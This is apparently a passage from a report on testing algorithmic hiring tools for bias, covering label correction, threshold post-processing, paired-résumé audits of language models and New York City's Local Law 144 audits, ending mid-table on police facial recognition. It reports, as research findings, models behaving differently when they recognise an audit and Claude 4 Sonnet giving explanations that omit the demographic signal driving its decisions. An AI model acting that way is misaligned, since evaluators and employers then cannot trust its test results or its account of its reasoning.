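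The researchers then applied a common repair, which equalises base rates in the training data. They randomly deleted older applicants without a callback until both age groups had the same callback rate. Amsterdam tried a related repair, reweighting, on its welfare model. The repair seemed to overcorrect when the researchers used the employers' decisions as the test labels. The random forest's false positive rate went from 3.8 percentage points higher for younger applicants to 3.1 points lower. But when the researchers corrected the test labels, the repaired model's rate was 4.2 points higher for younger applicants. The neural network's gap was 9.5 points, which is large for a model that shortlists only 16% of people.

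Suppose, for example, that 1,000 younger and 1,000 older applicants are equally qualified, and 150 in each group deserve a callback. Recruiters call back 200 younger and 100 older applicants. To correct the labels, a researcher has to remove 50 callbacks from the younger group and add 50 to the older one. A model that has learned the recruiters' preferences will have shortlisted many of those 50 younger applicants, say 40, and few of the 50 older ones, say 10.

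| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Not called back by recruiters | 800 | 900 |
| Of these, shortlisted by the model | 80 | 90 |
| False positive rate on recruiters' decisions | 10% | 10% |
| Not deserving a callback, after correction | 850 | 850 |
| Of these, shortlisted by the model | 80 + 40 = 120 | 90 − 10 = 80 |
| False positive rate on corrected labels | 14.1% | 9.4% |

The model passes the test on the recruiters' decisions because those decisions count its favouritism as correct prediction.

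The size of the hidden gap depends on which labels the researcher changes. If the model had shortlisted only 5 of the 50 people relabelled in each group, both corrected rates would be 10%. Sariola and colleagues chose the labels with a random forest that predicted each applicant's chance of a callback twice, once as if younger and once as if older. They removed callbacks from the younger applicants whom youth had helped most. The algorithm as printed adds callbacks for the older applicants whom youth would have helped least, which contradicts its stated purpose and may be a misprint.

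The figure of about 10 points is therefore less certain than the general finding that biased labels can reverse the apparent direction of a disparity. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that their correction could introduce its own biases and that nobody knows the applicants' true quality. The models were also weak. Given one applicant who got a callback and one who didn't, they ranked the one with the callback higher only 58% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

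More discrimination in the labels made the test more misleading. When the researchers resampled the data to double the callback gap to 10 points, the repaired random forest appeared to favour older applicants by 3.8 points, but it favoured younger ones by 13.3 points when measured against corrected labels. Training on corrected labels worked better than equalising base rates. On the original data, it cut the random forest's gap from 4.2 points to 1.7 and reduced accuracy slightly.

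Most employers can't copy this method, because real applicants are not matched. When callback rates in ordinary records differ by age, nobody knows how much of the difference reflects qualifications. In another experiment, the researchers resampled the data so that 90% of younger and 10% of older applicants spoke Spanish, a skill that employers rewarded. The neural network then appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points, but younger ones by 27 points on corrected labels. The correction still assumed that both groups deserved equal callback rates, even though far more of the younger applicants now had a useful skill, so part of the 27 points may not be discrimination.

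### Adjusting thresholds after training

Many institutions buy a model and cannot retrain it. They can still use post-processing, which leaves the model unchanged but alters how its scores become decisions, usually by setting a different threshold for each group. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, a widely available post-processing tool, in eight evaluations covering criminal justice, income, law school, two kinds of lending, health care, education and a benchmark collection. Two evaluations used the same law school records, so there were seven independent sources.

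Narla trained up to three kinds of model on each dataset and measured the largest gap in selection rates between any two groups, before and after asking the tool for demographic parity. Among the 14 cases that started with a gap above 20 points, the repair reduced the gap in 9. Among the 4 that started below 5 points, it increased the gap in 3. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

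| Data and groups | Model | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, by race | Logistic regression | 32.9 | 1.0 | 14.8 |
| Law school, by race | Random forest | 33.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Law school, by race | Gradient boosting | 34.2 | 1.4 | 15.9 |
| School mathematics, by sex | Random forest | 23.5 | 36.3 | 7.6 |
| COMPAS, by race | Logistic regression | 54.5 | 71.4 | 3.5 or less |
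| Farm loans, by business type | Gradient boosting | 0.9 | 3.1 | Not calculated |

Some of the apparent harm came from how Narla measured it. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and a group of one can only have a selection rate of 0% or 100%. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the gap for logistic regression fell from 38.5 to 18.7 points, and the repair helped in 13 of the 14 high-disparity cases.

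The remaining failure, in school mathematics, had a different cause. The tool chose its thresholds using the same records the random forest had learned from. The forest had practically memorised those records, so its scores for them were a poor guide to its scores for new students. When the thresholds were chosen on separate records, the gap fell to 0.7 points. An institution using this method therefore needs to set aside data for choosing thresholds as well as for the final test.

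A repair can also equalize selection rates while greatly increasing the number of people flagged. One credit model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The repair brought that ratio to 0.97, but the model then predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from under 4%. Only 20% defaulted. A lender that acted on these predictions would turn away many more of the poorest borrowers, the group the repair was supposed to help.

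The fairness requirement may not be the main cause of that increase. Narla's original models used a standard threshold, while the tool chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, which weights people who default and people who repay equally even though defaults are rarer. That objective alone can lead a model to predict many more defaults. Narla did not run a version with the new objective and no fairness requirement, so the accuracy losses in the table combine the effects of both.

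The same change complicates the farm loan result, which Narla treats as the clearest case of harm. The original model flagged only about 2% of businesses, which left little room for a gap in percentage points. The repaired model flagged 16% to 19%. The largest gap grew, but the ratio between partnerships and corporations improved from 0.65 to 1.04. Whether the repair made this model less fair therefore depends on the choice between differences and ratios. On either measure, it is hard to defend flagging businesses at more than three times the true default rate of 5%.

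Narla sensibly recommends checking the initial gap before applying a repair, but the cutoffs of 20 and 5 points rest on few cases. Checking more than one criterion is also worthwhile. For gradient boosting on the school data, a repair aimed at equalized odds cut the gap in error rates by 64%, while one aimed at demographic parity cut the gap in selection rates by only 9%.

### Language models and paired résumés

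Some employers now screen applicants with large language models, which produce text in response to written instructions. Researchers test these models with paired résumés that are identical except for a signal of race or sex, usually the name. They don't need to know who would have done the job well, because both résumés describe the same qualifications. If the decisions differ systematically, the signal caused the difference.

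In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted one of the largest field experiments on human employers, which found that US employers called back applicants with distinctively White names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Gao and colleagues gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level job postings and asked for a yes or no on each candidate.

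GPT-3.5, a 2023 model from OpenAI, answered yes only for the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only for the Black-named candidate in 443. Dividing the difference by the total number of pairs gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White-named candidates. Every later model tested either had no significant gap or favoured Black-named candidates, by up to 3.01 points. Similarly, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

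Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models less biased first overshot and then became more precise. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and the panel contains only one model from 2023.

A small average gap can also hide many changed decisions. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the two candidates received different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving the 3-point gap. An applicant who was rejected under one name but would have been accepted under another might still consider the decision unfair, even if the opposite happened to someone else.

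Other recent experiments have found even smaller average effects. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) tested three models and first confirmed that they responded to real differences in candidate quality. The researchers then tried to provoke bias by weakening the candidates, relaxing the instructions and adding language about cultural fit, but the effects of race and sex stayed very small. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For rankings in lending and triage, however, the data were not precise enough to rule out an effect as large as one published earlier.

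Averages by race and by sex can also miss differences among combinations of the two. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment in which five models scored about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names and qualifications. The models gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men.

### Adding realistic hiring context

The wording of a prompt, the written instruction given to a language model, can affect whether bias appears. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with simple prompts that asked a model to screen a résumé and warned it against discrimination. With these prompts, racial gaps in interview rates were under 2 points for the four open models they tested.

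They then kept the warnings and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. For Mistral Small, an open model, the gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta. Across all models and settings, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

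The effect was hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the racial gap in the Meta setting, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gaps, but deleting it left them about the same size.

Reading the models' explanations did not help detect the bias. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or sex. Removing names did not eliminate the bias. When résumés listed an alumni group from a historically Black college or a predominantly White one, the models favoured candidates from the historically Black college. A college can also signal things other than race, such as prestige, so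 this comparison isolates the effect of race less well than changing names does.

Karvonen and Marks also tried a repair inside the model. A language model represents text as lists of numbers, and the average difference between its numbers for Black and White candidates gives a direction associated with race. The repair moves every candidate's numbers to the midpoint along that direction, and does the same for sex. It reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting tested, including the one with colleges. On a general knowledge test, the models' accuracy fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, which customers of commercial models usually don't have.

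It is not clear why context mattered so much here and so little in *Minimal But Conditional*. The experiments used different models, résumés and prompts, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to any one of these. Selectivity probably matters, because a name is most likely to change the decision about a borderline candidate, and a model that accepts nearly everyone has few borderline candidates. Yet weakening the candidates, which should also create borderline cases, did not produce large gaps in the later experiment. An employer would be unwise to assume that either result applies to its own prompt.

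### How the format of a test creates or hides bias

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers ask the model. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave nine open models 620 versions of résumés for jobs in Sydney. The versions differed only in a passage about activities and interests, which hinted at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. When the models had to choose between two résumés, one comparison produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. Seven of the nine models called a tie at least 94% of the time when they were allowed to, and the apparent disparity disappeared.

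When a model must choose between two candidates it rates equally, any slight bias, such as one toward the résumé that comes first, determines the outcome. In a direct contest, a ratio of 0.39 means one side wins about 72 times in 100 and the other 28, which looks like severe discrimination even if the model rates the two almost equally. Vohra and Ravikiran likewise found that being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect they measured.

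Researchers can reduce this problem by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results, as *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) did with 18 models. This cancels a preference for the first position, but not a preference for another irrelevant feature, such as a longer résumé. Allowing ties addresses both, although it may hide a slight preference that would matter when an employer has only one vacancy.

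Scores have the opposite weakness, because averages can hide rare but large effects. Chen and Xiao found that any common effect of background on suitability scores was below 0.13 points out of 100. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), which tested Indian names, also found no overall effect on scores. But the model DeepSeek gave one surgeon's résumé 30 points under the name "Rahul Damor", whose surname is associated with officially recognised disadvantaged castes and tribes, and 70 under "Rahul Tiwari". This pair is a reason to test the model an employer intends to use on the job it will be used for, though one pair does not establish a pattern.

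The models may also recognise that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the models nearly always did so when an audit's purpose was obvious. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, its test results will look better than its decisions in use. The experiment does not establish how often this happens in hiring.

### Models that seem fair because they cannot judge

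A selection no better than a random draw can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds, as the earlier mortgage example showed. A screening tool that gives every applicant a score of 75 can also satisfy both, and a fairness test alone would not reveal that the tool is useless for hiring.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested eight widely used language-model platforms in two experiments. The first compared matched résumés with different racial and gender signals and found biases that varied with the job and the combination of race and sex. The second tested competence by submitting résumés that did not fit the job and résumés with manipulated keywords. Several of the platforms that had seemed relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience.

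Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality". The group results really are similar, but only because the model's judgements have little to do with the candidates. Sariola and colleagues studied a different problem, in which a model learned the recruiters' preferences and the test failed to detect them. Chen and Xiao encountered a milder form of Webster's problem. Most of their models recommended every candidate for the shortlist, so there were no differences in selection to measure. The models may still have been competent, because the researchers had written all the résumés to meet the jobs' mandatory requirements.

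The remedy is to include candidates who ought to receive different results. *Minimal But Conditional* did this by checking that its models recognised stronger candidates, which makes its small demographic effects more convincing. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, tested a ranking system with both suitable and unsuitable candidates. The test could therefore detect unqualified people wrongly moved up the ranking as well as qualified people wrongly moved down. Score changes and shortlisting rates stayed within the researchers' tolerances, but two measures of the ranking gave borderline results. One of these concerned the neutral résumés, which had no added demographic signal, so a borderline result is not necessarily evidence of bias.

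### From paired résumés to real applicants

A well-run paired test can show that a name changed a model's decisions under the chosen conditions, but not how many applicants a tool harms. The size of the effect is also hard to interpret without the selection rate. In a 2004 field experiment that Gao and colleagues use as a benchmark, about 6.5% of Black-named applicants received callbacks, and the rate for White-named applicants was 3.2 points higher. Because callbacks were rare, this gap gave White-named applicants a 50% advantage, for an impact ratio of about 0.67. If the rates had been 60% and 63.2%, the same gap would have given a ratio of 0.95.

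Paired tests also miss disparities that arise from the qualifications themselves. Suppose a model rejects anyone with a two-year career break. Changing the name on a résumé doesn't change the decision, so the model passes the test. But if more women than men have such breaks, it will reject women more often. Whether that is unfair depends partly on whether a break predicts worse job performance, which a test with fictitious people cannot determine.

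Real hiring also involves more steps than most experiments include. A recruiter may overrule the model, or may never see the people it ranks low. Karvonen and Marks note that their realistic prompts generally lacked a detailed job description, which a real screening tool would normally have. Zhao and Wei (2026) argue in their review of AI recruitment research, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, that good results on individual candidates or pairs cannot support claims about a whole hiring process. Estimating how often a tool disadvantages people requires records of actual applicants and decisions, such as those from a hiring pipeline in Barcelona.

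## Published bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

New York City requires employers to publish figures on how applicants fare when software screens them. The law took effect in July 2023 and was the first to require bias audits of commercial software. Unlike paired-résumé studies, most of the published audits use records of real applicants, but they omit much of the information needed to guarantee fairness.

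### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening candidates for a job or promotion with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $500 for the first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one.

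The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, wrote the rules for the calculation. If a tool selects candidates, auditors report each group's selection rate. If it scores them, auditors report each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group scoring above the median of the whole sample. Auditors use these rates to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, which can expose fairness gerrymandering. They may omit the ratio for any group making up less than 2% of the data.

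New York City's rules for bias audits set no pass mark. They include a sample audit of a "culture fit" score in which 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men. This gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33, far below the federal four-fifths threshold. The employer could post this result and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

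Comparing how many men and women score above the median can also miss a disparity at the cutoff the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit reports a ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the women's ratio at that cutoff is 5/15, or 0.33.

### 116 audits in 44 reports

The city keeps no public register of the audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for them on employers' careers pages, in job descriptions and privacy policies, on auditors' websites and through search engines. They also compared their list with other researchers' lists. Some employers had overwritten the previous year's audit at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team could verify it.

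Researchers found 44 bias audit reports from July 2023 to early November 2024, posted by 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of position as one audit. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a report. An industry survey found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, although much of that software may fall outside the city's audit law.

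These are some of the findings:

| What the audits contained | Share |
|---|---|
| Audits with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| Separate breakdowns, such as one tool's results by race, with at least one ratio below 0.8 | 23% |
| Audits with at least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Audits that reported missing race or sex data for some applicants | 83% |
| Audits without an identifiable date of first use | 86% |
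| Audits without an identifiable job role | 62% |

Ratios below 0.8 appeared only in breakdowns by race or by race and sex together, not in those by sex alone. In 41% of the breakdowns with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest had no clear pattern.

Under the city's definition, an impact ratio can't exceed 1, because the comparison group is the one with the highest rate. The ratios above 1 arose mainly because auditors chose the comparison group differently. This makes ratios from different reports hard to compare.

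### Pooled records and invented applicants

Three quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records from actual use of the tool. An employer can post a report based mainly on other companies' records if it contributed its own records to the pooled data or has never used the tool before.

Pooling data from several employers can hide a large disparity at one of them. Suppose one employer's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5. Other employers using the same tool select 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. Together they select 500 of 1,000 men and 475 of 1,000 women, so the pooled ratio is 0.95, and the first employer can post that figure on its website. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in a report came from the employer that posted it.

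The same problem arises when an audit combines different jobs. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford study of 4 million applications that found racial disparities for particular positions. Averages across positions had hidden these disparities.

Some reports also appeared to repeat one another's results. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington each posted audits of tools from HireVue, a vendor of video interviews and assessments, and Gerchick and colleagues think these audits probably include results from the same analyses. The companies may have used shared data, which the law permits, but this means that four favourable reports may all rest on the same evidence.

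Another 16% of the reports used "test data", which covers anything other than records of actual use. The rules allow this when an employer has too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, a phrase they do not define. In some cases, the auditor gave imaginary applicants scores from a random number generator. Such scores have nothing to do with race or sex, so apart from chance the ratios will be close to 1 whatever the real tool does. Another audit used test data that produced equal selection rates for every group. (Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the type of data in the remaining 9% of reports.)

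A new audit may contain no new evidence. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had an identifiable successor in 2024, and some of those successors appeared to cover the same period as the reports they replaced.

### How missing records can reverse a result

Applicants often decline to state their race or sex. The law requires an audit to report how many people have unknown demographics but leaves them out of the ratios. In several audits, these people far outnumbered those who were included.

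Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. They assumed that everyone with unknown demographics belonged to one group, and then considered two extremes, in which the tool had selected none of them or all of them:

> selected / (applicants + missing) ≤ group's selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) / (applicants + missing)

Dividing each end by the highest group's selection rate gives a range for the impact ratio.

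The city's rules include another example audit with illustrative figures. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%), the highest rate of any racial group. The published ratio of the two rates is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule. But the tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170/640, or 26.6%, and the ratio would be 0.51. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

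Here are the ranges for several groups in the same audit:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Published ratio | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 0.98 | 0.81 to 1.17 |
| Asian applicants | 616 | 302 | 0.95 | 0.67 to 1.23 |
| Black applicants | 390 | 170 | 0.84 | 0.51 to 1.27 |
| Native American or Alaska Native applicants | 41 | 18 | 0.85 | 0.12 to 1.78 |

The ratio for women stays above 0.8 even in this worst case, because the group is large and its published ratio is close to 1. The ratio for Black applicants would fall below 0.8 if as few as 22 of the 250 missing people were rejected Black applicants.

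The people with missing data are very unlikely to all belong to one group. Under the milder assumption that they have the same racial mix as everyone else, about 38 of the 250 would be Black. If the tool had rejected all 38, the ratio would be 0.77. If it had selected them at the same rate as other Black applicants, the ratio would stay at 0.84. However, even the wide ranges in the table may be too narrow, because the calculation keeps the other groups' selection rates fixed.

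Across the real audits that disclosed how many people had missing demographic data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one. These percentages don't estimate how many tools violate the four-fifths rule, because they include every ratio that could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues doubt that the milder assumption would hold in practice, since people who withhold their race may differ from those who state it.

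Auditors could narrow the ranges without learning anyone's race by reporting how many of the people with unknown demographics the tool selected. Suppose the tool in the model audit had selected 125 of these 250 people. At most 125 of them could then be rejected Black applicants, and the lowest possible ratio for Black applicants would rise from 0.51 to 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish selection rates for people with unknown demographics, which the law doesn't require.

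### Which employers publish

The audits that researchers can find are probably not typical. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, as job seekers might, about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from only 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the others were breaking the law. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats the same score as one of several equally important factors needs no audit. Wright and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty "null compliance". When no audit can be found, the employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, might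 have hidden the audit in an obscure part of its website, or might have seen the results and withheld them.

Employers with poor results have a strong reason to withhold them. At the maximum rate of $1,500 a day, one continuing violation would cost $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and publishing a ratio of 0.6 might lead to one. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal safe harbour protects employers who publish under the city's law. An employer could instead fall outside the law by giving the tool's score less weight, which may or may not help applicants.

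Suppose 60 of 100 audited employers have only ratios above 0.8, and the other 40 have at least one below. If half of the first group publish their audits but only a tenth of the second do, 30 of the 34 published audits, or 88%, will show only ratios above 0.8, compared with 60% of all 100 audits. Nobody knows the real figures, because there is no list of unpublished audits.

According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the 13 different reports in Wright's study were above 0.8. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain this high share. The share is compatible with the later finding that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, because a full audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 20, and each independently has a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, there is a 56% chance that at least one will. The later finding also shows that many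 employers did post results with a low ratio, so selective publication is far from complete.

A fifth of the ratios in Wright's study had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups. The 2% rule often allows auditors to omit these groups, so the published results are most likely to leave out the people for whom the statistics are least certain.

### The auditors and their access to data

An auditor does not count as independent under the rules if it helped develop, distribute or use the tool, if it has an employment relationship with the employer or vendor during the audit, or if it has a significant financial interest in either. These conditions exclude obvious conflicts of interest, but the employer still chooses the auditor. Gerchick and colleagues mention the risk of "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for an auditor likely to give a favourable answer, and suggest licensing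 or accreditation as possible remedies.

Auditors told Groves and colleagues, whose interviews Gerchick and colleagues summarise, that they had difficulty getting the data they needed. They also worried that loose definitions would let bad actors cherry-pick data or follow the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. Data is hard to get partly because the law puts its duties on employers, who typically lease their tools. The vendor has the model and its training data, and the employer and its auditor may be unable to inspect them.

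The law requires only figures, but some auditors also give a pass-or-fail verdict. The auditor BABL AI reported that a candidate-matching tool sold by Eightfold had "passed" various standards, although demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published BABL AI audit in which a tool failed. This could mean that the firm's standards are easy to meet, that its clients' tools are good, or that clients do not publish failures.

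### Enforcement and the state's review

The city's department was never well prepared for this work. In June 2025, its commissioner told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and took an "education-first" approach (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department had received few complaints.

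The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged the enforcement system "ineffective". The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

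According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Both work for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts these audits. They add that the department took its list of companies from researchers who had tracked down published audits. The review therefore covered employers that had made some visible effort to comply, and it can't show how many of the employers with no audit should have had one.

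The low number of complaints is also weak evidence of compliance. Applicants seldom know how much weight an employer gives a score, and those who do complain may not reach the right office. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

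The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better tracking of complaints and more technical help from the city's technology office, but it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. These refusals matter because complaints are a poor way to find missing audits.

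The department has since become more active overall. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. The law firm lists hiring tools among the software that companies should review. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

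It is less clear that this has changed much for hiring audits. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144. In August 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still warned employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for low risk. The city has also ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees (City of New York, *Local Law 25 of 2026*, 2026).

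### Legal claims against audited tools

Lawsuits can also show whether a favourable audit was misleading, but so far they have provided little evidence on this. The best-known case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools had discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. He says he was turned down for more than 100 positions at companies that used the tools.

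The judge has held that federal law against job discrimination can apply to Workday as if it were an employer, because its customers have handed it screening they would otherwise do themselves. The ruling means Workday can be sued under that law, but it does not establish that the software discriminated. In June 2026, Dunham reported that the judge was also considering whether Workday could be liable under California law.

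Workday bought the hiring-software company HiredScore in 2024. Audits of HiredScore's tool were published in 2023 and 2024, and the court later extended the age-discrimination claims against Workday to applicants screened with HiredScore's features. Local Law 144 does not require auditors to examine age, so even a flawless audit under the law would not address those claims.

Eightfold is the clearest example of a company that was sued after one of its tools passed a published audit. According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* tests whether scoring applicants triggers duties under federal law on consumer reports, which covers files such as credit and background checks. Because it isn't a discrimination case, a ruling for either side would not show whether Eightfold's scores were fair.

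In 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint in Colorado alleging that HireVue and the software company Intuit discriminated against a deaf Indigenous woman, whom Intuit had rejected for a promotion after a HireVue video interview. HireVue responded that Intuit had not used its AI-based assessment. New York City's audits do not measure discrimination based on deafness.

To challenge a passing audit directly, a plaintiff would need evidence of disparities by race or sex in a particular employer's use of the tool. The published audits rarely provide this because they pool data and have missing records. Employers still face legal risk. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the Stanford study, told Dunham that "the legal exposure sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor".

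### The case for the audits

Employers and auditors can reasonably answer some of the criticism. The law requires a measurement but sets no standard of fairness, so an audit that reports a low ratio still meets the requirement. Many of the low ratios may also be due to chance. In the city's first model audit, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.79, for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of 17, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. If 0.8 were a fixed pass mark, whether the whole tool passed would depend on that one person.

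Pooling employers' data also has a legitimate purpose, because some companies have too little of their own. A company that hires 30 people a year could need decades to collect enough records to measure a modest disparity, and a company using a tool for the first time has none. Combined data from other employers is better evidence than data on invented applicants, provided the report makes clear whose data it is.

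Even critics of the law acknowledge some benefits. Wright and colleagues note that it has made more information about employers' tools public and created a market for auditors. Without the law, most of the 116 audits would probably not be available outside the companies. Cunningham and Witt, both employment lawyers, advise companies to test for discriminatory effects even where no law requires an audit. Some auditing firms have proposed refinements, including requiring auditors to reach a conclusion, as in financial auditing.

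Some companies' claims about their audits are much harder to defend. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group or indicate whether demographic data were missing. No audit under this law could support such a broad claim, because the law requires figures only for race and sex, and equal selection rates do not show that a tool judges qualified people equally well.

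### How other laws differ

Unlike New York City's law, recent state laws do not require published audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and has required them to tell employees when they use it. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, relies on notices to applicants and employees. It does not require bias audits, but a court or the state's human rights commission may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when deciding a discrimination claim.

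The European Union's AI Act treats software for recruiting and selecting candidates as high-risk and places most of the duties on the company that develops it. The developer must manage risks, check its training data for possible bias, keep technical documentation, and monitor the tool after selling it. Developers of hiring tools generally assess their own compliance, whereas New York requires an independent auditor. The Act also does not require anyone to publish selection rates or impact ratios. Regulators can demand the documentation, and they can fine a company that breaches these duties up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act allows developers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity under strict conditions to detect bias, which could reduce the problem of missing records. The duties for hiring tools were originally due to apply from August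 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027.

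## Two tests of the same police facial recognition system

Few of the New York audits can be checked against a second test of the same tool. In the east of England, however, two independent teams tested the live facial recognition software that Essex Police uses to scan crowds. One found that it recognised Black people significantly more often than others, and the other found no significant difference.

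Cameras on a police van film people walking past, and software from Corsight compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for, such as wanted suspects and missing children. Each comparison produces a score. If the score reaches a threshold, which Essex Police has set at 55 for every deployment, the software alerts an operator. If the operator agrees that the faces match, an officer approaches the person and checks their identity.

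Here the true positive rate covers passes by people on the watchlist, and the false positive rate covers passes by everyone else.

### How the two teams tested it

Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge sent 188 actors past working cameras on police vans in Chelmsford. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, instead ran the software on video that the Metropolitan Police had collected three years earlier to test another company's algorithm (*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition*, 2026).

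The table compares the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) results with the Cambridge results reported in Jennings's *Equality impact assessment* (2026), Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, and Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Recognition rates are for a threshold of 55.

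| | Cambridge | NPL |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 188 actors | 401 actors and police cadets |
| Conditions | Working cameras in Chelmsford, February 2025 | Video from London and Cardiff, July and August 2022 |
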